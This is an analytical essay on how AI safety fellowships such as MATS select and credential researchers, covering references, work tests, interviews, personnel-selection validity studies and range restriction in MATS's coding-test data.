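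Teichman conducted all the interviews himself and didn't report how many interviewees made each point, so it is hard to know how dominant this kind of evidence is. MATS also has an interest in the answer, because a large part of its work is supplying mentors who can vouch for people. The dismissal of academic referees may go too far, because among the biomedical students at North Carolina, referees' ratings were the only part of the application that clearly separated the more productive students from the less productive ones.

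Some of the organisations wanted every fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste, speed and independence. This would help employers who have never met the mentor. But mentors want their fellows to get jobs, and if employers begin to base hiring decisions on these evaluations, mentors will have the same reason to exaggerate as professors do. A programme could limit the damage by showing employers each mentor's ratings of all their fellows.

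### How a fellowship becomes a credential

In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, said that part of its purpose is to provide credibility. Fellows have passed a demanding selection process, and they leave with a reference from a senior researcher and usually a paper or other finished work. In a forum comment, Kidd suggested that without such programmes, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

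Everyone who finishes MATS can list it on a CV, so an employer who sees it there learns mainly that a mentor chose this person over many other applicants. The mentor made that choice before seeing the fellow do any research at MATS. To find out what the mentor learned over the next three months, an employer has to ask for a reference.

A place on one fellowship may also help people get into another. For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Chris Clay went through the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and found that 21.5% had done at least one other. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 9.5% had done another fellowship before and 20.2% did one afterwards. At MATS, 15.1% had done one before and 6.9% did one afterwards, which suggests that some people use less prestigious programmes as a step towards MATS. Clay doubted that this was efficient, but a commenter replied that undergraduates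 often do several internships.

### What became of MATS fellows

MATS has surveyed its alumni at least twice and quotes a better-known figure when advertising for applicants. Clay made a quick estimate for the nine fellowships.

| Source | People covered | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | First four programmes, up to summer 2023 | 72 people, 46% | 78% doing alignment research |
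| MATS survey, 2025 | Programmes up to 2025 | 123 people, opt-in, no rate given | Most at AI safety organisations |
| MATS advertisement | Alumni who finished before 2025 | None given | 80% in AI safety or security; 10% co-founded a start-up in the field |
| Clay | Nine fellowships | Perhaps a third to a half of alumni | About 80% in AI safety |

The 2024 figure of 78% is very uncertain because only 46% of the alumni replied. That was 72 people out of about 157, and 56 of them said they were doing alignment research. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were. It was probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

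According to MATS, the 78% combines the 49% who had a job or internship in the field with the 29% who were doing research independently. Some of the independent researchers may have preferred to work that way, but others may not have found a job. One alumnus had been applying for years to any AI safety position compatible with their personal constraints, and found short-term grants too stressful. Altogether, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post.

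When alumni explained in the 2025 survey how MATS had helped them, research or technical skill received 32 mentions, a stronger résumé 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. MATS concluded that alumni named connections and a stronger résumé more often than direct gains in skill. That holds only if you combine the last three categories, which gives 75 mentions, and the same person may have made more than one of them. Skill also came first in the 2024 survey, where 49% of alumni who had got past a first job interview said that MATS had improved their skills and 38% said that it had given them career capital that employers could recognise.

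These answers come from people who chose to reply, and MATS warns that the 2025 respondents were unusually engaged and successful. Alumni may also misjudge why they succeeded. Someone who gets a job after MATS can't easily tell whether their coding or their mentor's name impressed the employer.

### Selection, training or certification

MATS alumni may do well because the programme chose people who would have done well anyway. It may also have made them better researchers, or made their existing ability visible to employers. Selection must account for some of their success, because even a moderately accurate test picks people who will do much better than the average applicant, whether or not the programme teaches them anything.

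In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) saw this as a warning sign, because people that motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. She, an evaluation specialist who had recently come to AI safety, audited 17 of its talent programmes. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

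She proposed comparing applicants who barely got in with those who narrowly missed. Programmes already have the application scores, and anyone can look up whether a person works in AI safety 18 months later. Suppose 70% of the fellows just above the cut-off do, compared with 50% of the applicants just below it. If the two groups started out about equally able, the 20-point gap must come from training or certification rather than selection.

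To separate the effect of MATS's training from that of its credential and contacts, the programme could give fellows and non-fellows the same research task some months after the fellowship and have experts grade it without knowing who had been a fellow. If the fellows did better work, the training had probably helped. If both groups did equally well but employers still preferred the fellows, the advantage came from the credential and contacts. The programme could also choose fellows by lottery from among the strongest applicants. A commenter suggested giving those who lost the draw a certificate saying that they had qualified, so they would have part of the credential without the training.

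A single cohort might be too small for the comparison. MATS waitlisted only about 63 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, roughly half the number who received offers. If everyone in both groups counted as near the cut-off, a study of this size would detect a difference between 70% and 50% about three times out of four, but one between 70% and 60% only about a quarter of the time. Some waitlisted applicants would also join other fellowships, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Thomas-Walters therefore suggested combining data from several programmes.

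Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety faster, and doesn't claim that all of them would otherwise have stayed out. He opposed a lottery because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with. Thomas-Walters's main proposal avoids this problem because it uses past decisions and changes nobody's place. Someone with experience running a similar programme raised the more serious objection that a few exceptional participants may produce most of the value, and that comparing applicants near the cut-off reveals little about those few. Thomas-Walters answered that the exceptional participants were also the most likely to succeed without help. She may be right that they would find jobs anyway, but a good mentor could still change what they work on.

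Certification can be valuable even if it accounts for all of the difference. If a fellowship spends months finding out who is good and ten employers use the result, none of them has to repeat the search. But the fellowship's choices then matter a great deal, because all ten employers will share its mistakes.

### People without a referee

MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that only 250 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 named a referee at an AI safety organisation. Mentors shortlisted 19.6% of them, compared with 7.2% of the others. The applicants with such referees may have been stronger anyway. Still, a software engineer in a city without an AI safety office has few chances to meet a potential referee from the field. The engineer could have an excellent reference from a manager at a bank, but an AI safety employer won't know how high that manager's standards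 are.

Newcomers can get stuck if they need a referee to get a fellowship and a fellowship to get a referee. Those with the money and a visa can get around this by moving to Berkeley or London. Remote programmes can also provide a way in. Clay found 13 people who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, which offers part-time research projects that people can do from home.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that most fellowships select for research skills. Personal connections therefore seem to be the best way in for people who want to run organisations instead of doing research. Connections also helped people get grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which tended to favour applicants its managers already knew.

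### How early winners pull ahead

If each success makes the next one easier, two equally able people can end up with very different careers because one was lucky at the start. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) tests for it by comparing young researchers in the Netherlands whose grant applications scored just above the funding threshold with those who scored just below it. The scores were so close that luck largely decided who got funded.

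Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* says this happened because the winners had more resources to spend on further applications and some of the losers stopped competing. The winners were also 50% more likely to be professors by the start of 2018, according to *Inequality in science funding* (2018). Bol asked whether funders should count earlier grants as evidence of merit at all, and suggested encouraging narrow losers to apply again.

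The effect appears to be smaller elsewhere. In a replication across 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America, 26% of applicants who won an early grant later won a more senior one, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among those near the funding threshold, where winners and losers were most alike, the figures were 20% and 18%, so most of the overall gap reflected differences between the applicants. Reviewers didn't clearly favour earlier winners, who got more grants mainly because they applied more often. After five years, about 36% of them had applied again, compared with 29% of similar people who had lost.

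More money doesn't necessarily lead to better research. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that British medical researchers who won an early grant later raised more research income than those who didn't, but their other academic results were similar overall. Women who won a grant, though, gained more citations and influence than women who didn't.

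The Matthew effect could be stronger in AI safety than in these programmes. A Dutch scientist who narrowly missed a grant usually still had a PhD supervisor who could recommend them, but someone who narrowly misses an AI safety fellowship may go without the only mentor, project and referee they were likely to get that year. Employers also openly treat a fellowship place as evidence of ability, whereas reviewers in the replication seem to have given earlier grants little weight. Nobody has published a study that follows people who narrowly miss AI safety fellowships, so the claim that the effect is stronger there is a guess.

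### When vetting time is short

The best argument for relying on trusted referees is that it saves time. At the rate Oliver Habryka estimated, vetting 50 unknown applicants would take 250 to 500 extra hours, while a 20-minute call about each would take about 17 hours. Applicants also can't prepare for the call as easily as for an interview or a test, and referees have more to lose by exaggerating than applicants do. A small fund with volunteer managers would make worse decisions, or fewer of them, if it ignored this evidence.

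A strong reference is good evidence for a candidate, but the lack of one is weaker evidence against them. A funder should probably worry if someone has spent a year in an AI safety office and nobody there will recommend them. But if the candidate spent that year at a bank in Lagos, the funder can infer almost nothing about their ability from the missing reference. A funder that saves 200 hours by calling referees could spend some of that time on applicants who have none.

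## How do work tests and trials work, and do they predict performance?

If nobody can vouch for an applicant, evaluators can still judge them on work they do for the evaluation, from an hour of coding to several months in the job. Longer tests are more like research, but they take more of everyone's time, so evaluators can offer them to fewer people.

### Timed exercises and take-home tasks

Software marks the shortest tests, which last an hour or two and are usually unpaid. For its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS hired CodeSignal to test applicants to its experimental streams, hoping to save mentors time. It could afford tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who should take one.

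Of the people MATS accepted, 40% had a perfect score of 600, compared with 15% of applicants. Mentors therefore tended to choose good programmers, but the figures don't show whether those programmers became good researchers. One mentor rejected two applicants, one with a perfect score and one with a near-perfect score, then said in a survey that they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

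In a take-home task, the candidate works alone on a set problem, usually for a few hours, and a person grades the answer. Some employers pay candidates for this. MATS invites shortlisted applicants for its residency programme to either an interview or a paid work test, depending on their track and research area. A take-home can ask for a small experiment or a written analysis, so the grader sees reasoning that a coding score leaves out. Grading is fairer because the employer has chosen the question and often knows what a good answer looks like, but this means the candidate doesn't have to choose the question, which is one of the hardest parts of research.

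Employers are still experimenting with the format of work tests. MATS has tried a five-hour engineering take-home test and a separate test of research taste. Anthropic had to redesign one of its take-home tests because its models had become so good at it.

### Neel Nanda's research task

Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised about 60 MATS fellows, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page. In *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, Nanda (2025) set an admissions task that asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up of what they had learned. They could take up to two more hours to write a summary. Time spent learning about the field beforehand didn't count. Applicants could also submit work they had already done, but Nanda held it to a higher standard.

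Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant proposes a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the results clearly. He looks for technical skill, scepticism, pragmatism and good research taste. An applicant like Ivan, who compared his classifier with one that saw only the words, would do well on scepticism. Taste is harder to judge, partly because Nanda publishes a long list of suggested problems, and picking a good problem from the list shows less taste than finding one alone.

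Nanda strongly recommends using AI models for the task, including for code and writing, because he wants to know how well applicants would do research with the tools they would use on the job. He supplies a file of papers, tutorials and library code to load into a model. Applicants are responsible for the quality of the result, and he rejects write-ups that read like "LLM slop". A ban would be hard to enforce in an unsupervised task and would mainly handicap honest applicants. But allowing models means that Nanda is judging the applicant and the model together.

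About 32 applicants go on to a paid, five-week online exploration phase. They spend the first three weeks studying and doing short projects part-time, then work full-time in pairs on a two-week research sprint. Nanda chooses about eight of them, based largely on the sprint, for 12 weeks of in-person research. He then meets each pair for an hour and a half a week while they write a paper. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) lists the same planned numbers for the following round. People he turns down after the exploration phase still receive a stipend, which is $4,800 according to MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

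The sprint can correct some of the task's mistakes, because Nanda can drop candidates whose write-ups were better than their research. But good researchers whose write-ups he rejected don't get to take part in it. Working in pairs also makes it harder to tell who did what, and a strong candidate with a weak partner could lose a place.

In a comment on *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, Nanda called CV screening very noisy. He said the difference between what he learned from a CV and what he learned from his task, which then took ten hours, was "like night and day". He accepted many candidates who looked mediocre on paper. In one later cohort, five of his eight fellows had little previous experience with this kind of interpretability. Almost all his recent fellows have published a paper at a leading conference as joint first author.

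That record is impressive for a group with so many newcomers, but they also had months of supervision from Nanda, who hasn't published a comparison with people who failed the task. He calls his own assessments "super noisy", and some of the people he passed over after the exploration phase were clearly capable. In the same cohort, five of them found other MATS mentors by taking part, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers.

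### Open Philanthropy's 2018 recruiting round

In 2018, Open Philanthropy used a much longer trial to recruit research analysts, whose work would include assessing its past grants and questioning its reasons for choosing particular causes. Few of them would work on AI safety, but the job resembled research because the questions were open and often new to the organisation. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes how the trial went.

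Open Philanthropy first asked applicants for a résumé. More than a hundred had very strong résumés and seemed to share its aims. The next stages were three paid remote work tests and an interview. Open Philanthropy then invited 17 people to a three-month in-person trial, and 12 took part. They received a salary, health insurance and help with moving, plus three months' severance pay if they didn't get an offer. Open Philanthropy hired four of the 12, and hired a fifth person without a trial because their work tests were so good.

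Graders marked the work tests without knowing who had taken them. Some of the tests came from GiveWell, which had refined them over several years and knew what a good answer looked like. Muehlhauser thought these were fairer and more reliable, but less relevant to the job. A new test, which simulated evaluating a possible grant, gave some indication of who would fit the job, but it may also have rewarded people who already knew certain ideas. An AI safety employer could easily make the same mistake by setting a question about a familiar research agenda.

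During the trial, nearly everyone evaluated the likely impact of Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme and did at least one project closer to their own likely specialism. In most cases, Open Philanthropy didn't feel it had a good idea of who would suit the job until about two months in. Muehlhauser doubted it could find out in much less than four to six weeks, even for most people who had reached the late stages.

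He partly blamed the work. Much of it was new, so Open Philanthropy had no finished examples to show participants, and they didn't know how it would judge them. The trial was also more stressful than Open Philanthropy had expected. The organisation decided to try out far fewer people in future and to fit each trial to the person.

The 12 trials took 36 months of paid work. If all eight people who weren't hired received severance, Open Philanthropy paid for 60 months, or 15 for each of the four people it hired from the trial. The trials made it more confident in its hiring decisions. But Muehlhauser doesn't report how the new analysts later performed, so his account doesn't show whether those decisions were more accurate than decisions based on the work tests would have been. He suspected that several people Open Philanthropy hadn't hired could excel there in the future.

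### A short grant with a renewal decision

A funder can also pay for a few months of research and then decide whether to continue, as MATS does with its fellows. After the winter 2023–24 programme, which lasted about ten weeks, 50 fellows applied for an extension of almost four months. MATS had accepted 36 of them and was still deciding on two.

MATS considered the mentor's endorsement, the grade for a research plan and whether the fellow had found outside funding. The plan had to describe a risk from AI, how research could reduce it, and a project that would contribute. Ten former fellows graded the plans, and the median mark was 76 out of 100. MATS valued outside funding partly because it showed that someone else had assessed the research.

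These checks may be less independent than they look. MATS tells fellows that its leaders, and probably the funders too, will ask for the mentor's endorsement and usually defer to it. A grant to a fellow with an enthusiastic mentor might therefore reflect only the mentor's opinion.

A renewal decision draws on more real research than any of the other formats, including what the person did when an experiment failed. But the mentor has often helped choose the project, a problem that shorter tests avoid. At MATS, mentors most commonly shaped their fellows' projects, and some assigned a topic. An evaluator who wants to judge a fellow's research taste has to find out which decisions were the fellow's own. Fellows also had to seek funding for the extension about halfway through the programme, when they had only a few weeks of results.

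### What an interview can reveal

Most employers decide much faster than this, usually from a CV and three to ten hours of interviews, according to *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*. The Apollo Research hirer who wrote it had conducted roughly 70 to 100 interviews that year and was surprised by how well they showed whether someone suited a job. A good question quickly reveals the limits of a person's knowledge, and it is very hard to pretend to be a good machine learning engineer for 60 minutes.

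The same hirer had applied for several AI safety jobs in 2022 without receiving an offer. Some companies asked general coding and mathematics questions, while others used problems from their own work, which gave applicants a better idea of the job. In research interviews, candidates presented their past work and answered questions about it. The hirer often knew who had got the job instead, and each time thought the employer had chosen correctly.

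This is generous, but it is weak evidence that interviews work, because the hirer judged the successful candidates by general impression, much as an interviewer does, and nobody saw how the rejected candidates would have performed.

The Apollo hirer could recognise a good engineer in an hour, while Open Philanthropy needed two months to do the same for an analyst. Differences between the jobs probably explain much of this gap. Finding a fault in a training program during an interview is close to what an engineer does at work, whereas Open Philanthropy's analysts had to work out what a good answer would look like. AI safety employers hire for both kinds of work, so a method that suits one vacancy may be useless for another.

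### Two rankings of selection methods

Psychologists have studied hiring in other fields for about a century. In *The validity and utility of selection methods in personnel psychology* (1998), Schmidt and Hunter combined 85 years of results to estimate how well 19 selection methods predict job performance. Work samples were the best predictor, just ahead of tests of general cognitive ability and structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same prepared questions and is scored in the same way. One of the three best combinations was an ability test and a work sample, which together had a correlation of 0.63 with job performance.

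Employers and researchers relied on these figures for more than 20 years. Then Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that many of them were much too high. Based on their estimates, the last column of the table gives the range that contains the middle 80% of results across workplaces.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Middle 80% of workplaces |
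|---|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

Suppose again that 1,000 people apply for 100 places. If work sample scores have a correlation of 0.54 with performance, choosing the 100 highest scorers would select about 35 of the 100 best applicants. With a correlation of 0.33, it would select about 23. A lottery would select about 10.

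Structured interviews predict job performance best on average, but a badly designed one can predict it less well than an ordinary work sample. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a cautious employer should look at the low end of each method's range as well as its average.

### Why the estimates fell

In the studies behind the 1998 figure for cognitive ability, test scores had an average correlation of 0.28 with job performance, usually measured by a supervisor's rating. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, which makes any test look less accurate than it is. Correcting for this disagreement raised the correlation to 0.36, and then correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues accepted the first correction but thought the second had no good basis.

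Correcting for range restriction makes sense when an employer used the test to decide whom to hire. But in about 80% of the studies, the employer had already hired the test-takers in some other way.

Suppose a company hires the top tenth of applicants by interview and later gives its staff a coding test. If interview scores and coding scores have a correlation of 0.5, the spread of coding scores among staff will be about 0.89 of the spread among all applicants. If the company had hired by coding test instead, the figure would be 0.41. Earlier reviews often measured this narrowing, called range restriction, in studies of applicants and then applied the same large correction to studies of existing staff.

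The correction that produced the 0.51 would be right only if the method employers originally used to choose people had correlated at least 0.80 with the ability test. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation above about 0.50 between two different kinds of selection method.

Newer studies also lowered some of the estimates. Sackett and colleagues later reported an analysis of 113 studies from this century, which put the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance at only 0.23. One possible reason is that fewer people now work in manufacturing and more work in teams, where performance also depends on other things.

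Oh, Le and Roth (2023) disputed that range restriction was so small. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, they described conditions in which it could be substantial even among existing staff. Sackett and colleagues agreed that this could happen if the employer had hired a tenth of applicants or fewer by a method very similar to the new test, but they thought it implausible that the typical study was like this.

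Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, replied that range restriction may have occurred even when a study gives no figure for it. They pointed to older reviews in which studies of applicants and studies of existing staff had produced about the same correlations, which would be surprising if range restriction had affected only the studies of applicants. They also cited evidence that the spread of ability scores among staff is often only 0.7 to 0.8 of the spread among applicants. They proposed estimating the spread among applicants from national data and reducing that estimate somewhat, because people who apply for the same job are more alike than the whole workforce.

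If the spread among staff were 70% of the spread among applicants, the estimate for cognitive ability would rise from 0.31 to roughly 0.42, the same as the uncorrected estimate for structured interviews. Sackett and colleagues have the better argument against applying one correction to everything, but their critics are probably right that making no correction leaves some estimates too low.

AI safety employers don't need to settle this dispute, because they rarely give general ability tests, and the methods they do use, such as structured interviews and work samples, rank fairly high in both lists. It should mainly affect how much they trust a single result. Employers can also combine methods. When Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of many combinations of five common methods, the average fell only from 0.51 under the old estimates to 0.47 under the new ones. A mediocre interview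 should therefore count for less if the candidate has also done an excellent research task.

### Most of these jobs are not research

Hardly any of this evidence comes from research jobs. The data behind the 1998 estimate for cognitive ability came mostly from manufacturing. A factory supervisor can usually see within weeks who works well, so the ratings in these studies probably measure performance better than an early opinion about a safety researcher would. The new estimate for cognitive ability averages jobs of every level of difficulty, and some critics think this makes it understate how much ability matters in complex work.

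Work samples are also harder to interpret when the applicant is new to the field. Schmidt and Hunter recommended them for experienced workers, and Sackett and colleagues say they don't generally suit jobs people learn after being hired. A physicist who applies for an interpretability fellowship has research experience but may never have studied the internals of a language model. If their work sample is poor, they might lack ability or just need another month of practice. Nanda doesn't count learning beforehand towards the time limit, which helps applicants who have time to prepare.

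Tests and jobs also differ in how hard people try. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which people reach for a short time when they know someone is watching, from typical performance over a longer period. The American army, for example, had trained observers watch soldiers do set tasks such as mending a broken radio. Most soldiers would have tried their best, so the tests don't show how carefully they did the same job on an ordinary day. Nanda's task has the same limitation, because someone may do 12 excellent hours of research but lose interest after three months without a result. A long trial is better at revealing this, although candidates still know that someone is judging them.

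### Who pays for a long test

Suppose 400 people each spend 14 hours on a research task for eight places. That is 5,600 hours of work, or 700 hours per place. At $30 an hour, the rate of the MATS stipend in winter 2023–24, paying them all would cost $168,000. Grading would cost much less, since it would take 100 hours at 15 minutes per write-up.

Paying only a shortlist of 100 people would cost $42,000. But the programme would have to choose the shortlist from CVs or something equally quick, which might exclude the people who look mediocre on paper, whom the task was meant to find. An unpaid task open to everyone would also exclude some people.

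Nanda tries to make the task worthwhile for everyone who does it. He says that applicants often learn a lot, and that some who failed told him they enjoyed it so much that they decided to pursue a research career. This feedback may be skewed, because applicants who felt they had wasted two days have less reason to write to him.

A student can do twelve hours of work in a long weekend, but a parent with a full-time job might need several weeks of evenings. The exploration phase then requires two weeks of full-time work. Nanda warns that people with jobs may struggle to find the time, and that most events are in the evening in Britain, which is night in much of Asia. Open Philanthropy's trial demanded more. People had to spend three months there in person, and only a third of them got a job at the end. Severance pay made this less risky, but didn't help anyone whose employer wouldn't take them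 back.

Fewer than 1% of Open Philanthropy's applicants explicitly withdrew, and Muehlhauser took this as a sign that the demanding process might have put off fewer good people than he had feared. The figure doesn't count people who read about the process and never applied, or people who never heard of the job. Grading tests without names can't make up for a narrow pool of applicants, and of the 58 who did best on the work tests, 90% had learned of the job through several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks and none through cold outreach.

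MATS acknowledges that its difficult applications may discourage some promising people. It says it would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant" because mentors' time is scarce. Of the mentors it surveyed, 74% would otherwise have spent that time on their own research projects. This makes sense for a programme with few mentors, but much of the harm falls on the strong people it rejects.

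Even a fair and well-paid test may be too short to show much research taste. Nanda says that taste takes a long time to develop because researchers get so little feedback on it, and he sees lending his own to fellows as his main job. A 12-hour limit also favours questions that fit that time, so a researcher who is good at recognising which six-month projects are worthwhile has to set that strength aside to pass. Graders could ask applicants which problems they rejected and why, and what result would have made them give up on the one they chose. This would take perhaps another half-hour of each applicant's time, and an interviewer could follow up to check how well applicants understood their answers.

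## What did the MATS data show about selection and later performance?

MATS is one of the few AI safety programmes with enough past fellows to check whether its selection methods work. An analysis dated 10 May 2026 compares applications from five MATS cohorts with what mentors and others later thought of the people MATS chose. The analysis has no named author and is on a website separate from MATS's own, but someone at MATS, or working for it, probably wrote it, because it uses detailed application records and makes recommendations for the next cohort.

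MATS's website supports the general outline of the analysis. The *Summer 2026* page gives the same number of fellows, 120, and another page tells applicants that MATS selects about 4% to 7% of them. Neither page gives the statistical results. The text of the analysis contradicts its tables in places. For example, it describes mathematical skill as a strong disadvantage with mentors in AI control, while the table shows a small advantage. The tables are safer to rely on where the two differ.

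### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

In earlier cohorts, each stream reviewed its own applicants, though the cohort just before summer 2026 also had some central review. For summer 2026, MATS moved most early screening to a central three-stage process.

Applicants first described their background and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. A language model removed those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. In the second stage, a language model graded the remaining applications against set criteria, and a combined score largely decided who advanced in empirical research. Those who advanced then applied to specific streams, whose mentors ranked the people they wanted, often after an interview or work test.

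| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| At least one stream showed interest | 519 | 24% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

The second stage removed 1,187 people, almost twice as many as the mentors later turned down. So mentors never read most of the unsuccessful applications.

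### The scoring formula

The score for empirical research ran from 0 to 4. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up 50% of the technical part, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. Relevance was 1 if the applicant's research experience directly matched the streams they were interested in, 0.85 if it came from a neighbouring area, and 0.60 if it was more distant.

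The next table applies the formula to a strong engineer without papers and a published researcher who is a weaker engineer. The input scores are illustrative.

| | Engineer | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 1 | 4 |
| Relevance | 0.85 | 1 |
| Machine learning engineering | 4 | 2 |
| Software engineering | 4 | 1 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 3 |
| Soft skills | 3 | 3 |
| Technical skills (weighted average) | 3.6 | 1.9 |
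| **Final score** | **2.14** | **3.12** |

The researcher would score higher than the engineer even if the researcher's papers were in a distant field (2.32) and the engineer had perfect technical marks (2.28). The average score was 2.46 among empirical applicants who reached the mentors and 1.78 among most of those who didn't, so the engineer might or might not have reached them.

The engineer's score depends a lot on how the language model rates their work history. If it counted three years of finding faults in model training as research experience and rated it 2 instead of 1, the score would rise to 2.56. Applicants without papers therefore have good reason to describe the investigative part of their work in detail, instead of listing the systems they built.

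MATS chose the weights by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* also calculated which weights would best match the mentors' rankings. Research skills and mathematics gained weight, while machine learning engineering fell to zero. With these weights, the gap between the two invented applicants would grow from about 1 point to 1.6. The new weights matched the rankings only slightly better than the old ones (an AUC of 0.71 instead of 0.67). The new weights could also easily change with another cohort, because only 65 of the 480 people in the calculation had been ranked.

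Mentors' preferences also varied by research area. According to MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, interpretability mentors strongly favoured mathematics and research skills, while AI control mentors put more weight on software engineering and soft skills. Screening all applicants with a single score can therefore reject an engineer before the control mentors who would have liked that person see the application.

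The score had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting whether any stream ranked an applicant, but it had also determined which applicants the mentors saw and could rank. Among those applicants, the AUC was 0.68. Both figures measure agreement with the mentors' choices. It is still unknown whether the score predicts good research, because mentors hadn't yet rated the summer 2026 fellows.

### Coding scores predicted admission but not mentors' ratings

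MATS had both CodeSignal scores and mentors' ratings for the three previous cohorts. All three took CodeSignal's test for experienced engineers, in which candidates build one project in stages. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admission and with the ratings mentors gave during the fellowship. The last column adds a rough 95% range for each correlation to show how much chance could have affected it.

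| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with ratings | Fellows | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 | −0.36 to +0.16 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 | −0.40 to +0.05 |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 | −0.21 to +0.25 |

Applicants with higher coding scores were clearly more likely to get in, but fellows with higher scores did not get better ratings once the fellowship began. Across the three cohorts combined, the correlation between coding scores and ratings was about −0.09, with a range of −0.23 to +0.05.

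The analysis calls this a paradox and recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. The correlations cover only people MATS had already chosen, partly for their coding scores, so they don't show that the test is useless for judging applicants, which would justify the recommendation.

### A useful test can look useless

Height helps in basketball, but in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*, Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022) found that it did not correlate significantly with points scored, or with a broader measure of a player's contribution, among 540 players from the 2018 season of the NBA, the top American league. Short players reach the NBA only if they are exceptional in other ways, while very tall players can get in with more ordinary skills. MATS mentors may similarly accept weaker programming from applicants with better research ideas, and vice versa.

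Suppose performance depends on coding and on one unrelated quality, such as research judgement, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants. A programme adds the two with equal weight and admits the top 10%, close to the 8% to 13% of test-takers whom MATS admitted in these cohorts. Among those admitted, the correlation between coding and the other quality is about −0.71, and the correlation between coding and performance falls from 0.5 to about 0.14.

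This could explain a disappointing result in a single cohort. If the correlation among fellows were 0.14, about one in eight cohorts of 70 fellows would show a correlation of zero or less. The results from cohorts 7 and 9 are each compatible with 0.14, but the cohort 8 result and the combined result are not.

If coding had nothing to do with performance in this example but still counted for half of the admission score, its correlation with performance among those admitted would be about −0.29 rather than zero. The programme would have admitted some people for a skill that didn't matter, and they would do worse than the people it admitted for research judgement. Huber and colleagues therefore argue that when a programme has used a test for admission, the absence of a negative correlation is evidence that the test works.

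But equal weights probably exaggerate the effect at MATS. With equal weights, coding scores would predict admission with an AUC of about 0.87, well above the actual figures. If coding counts half as much as the other quality, the AUC is about 0.74, which is much closer to them.

| Correlation among all applicants | Among those admitted, equal weights | Among those admitted, coding has half the weight |
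|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| 0 | −0.29 | −0.20 |

With the more realistic weights, the combined result of −0.09 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 among all applicants, and anything from just below zero to about 0.25 is plausible. The test may well be somewhat informative, but it is very unlikely to predict mentors' ratings strongly. If the other quality's correlation with performance is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the best estimate for coding falls almost to zero.

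Simulations of graduate admissions have produced similar distortions. In *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, Small (2017) simulated thousands of physics students whose performance depended on two measures, and admitted about 23% of them under various rules. Small found that the correlations among admitted students could depend as much on the admission rule as on what the measures really predicted. If a programme gave one measure too much weight, higher scores on that measure could even correlate with worse performance among the students it admitted.

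Researchers can partly correct for this. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, tried four corrections on simulated applicants whose true results they knew. The usual formula for range restriction, which assumes that the test alone decided who got in, underestimated how well the test predicted results. The other three, which accounted for both selection measures, were close to correct on average. MATS has coding scores for the applicants it rejected, so it could try these corrections, but it would also need a good record of what else the mentors considered.

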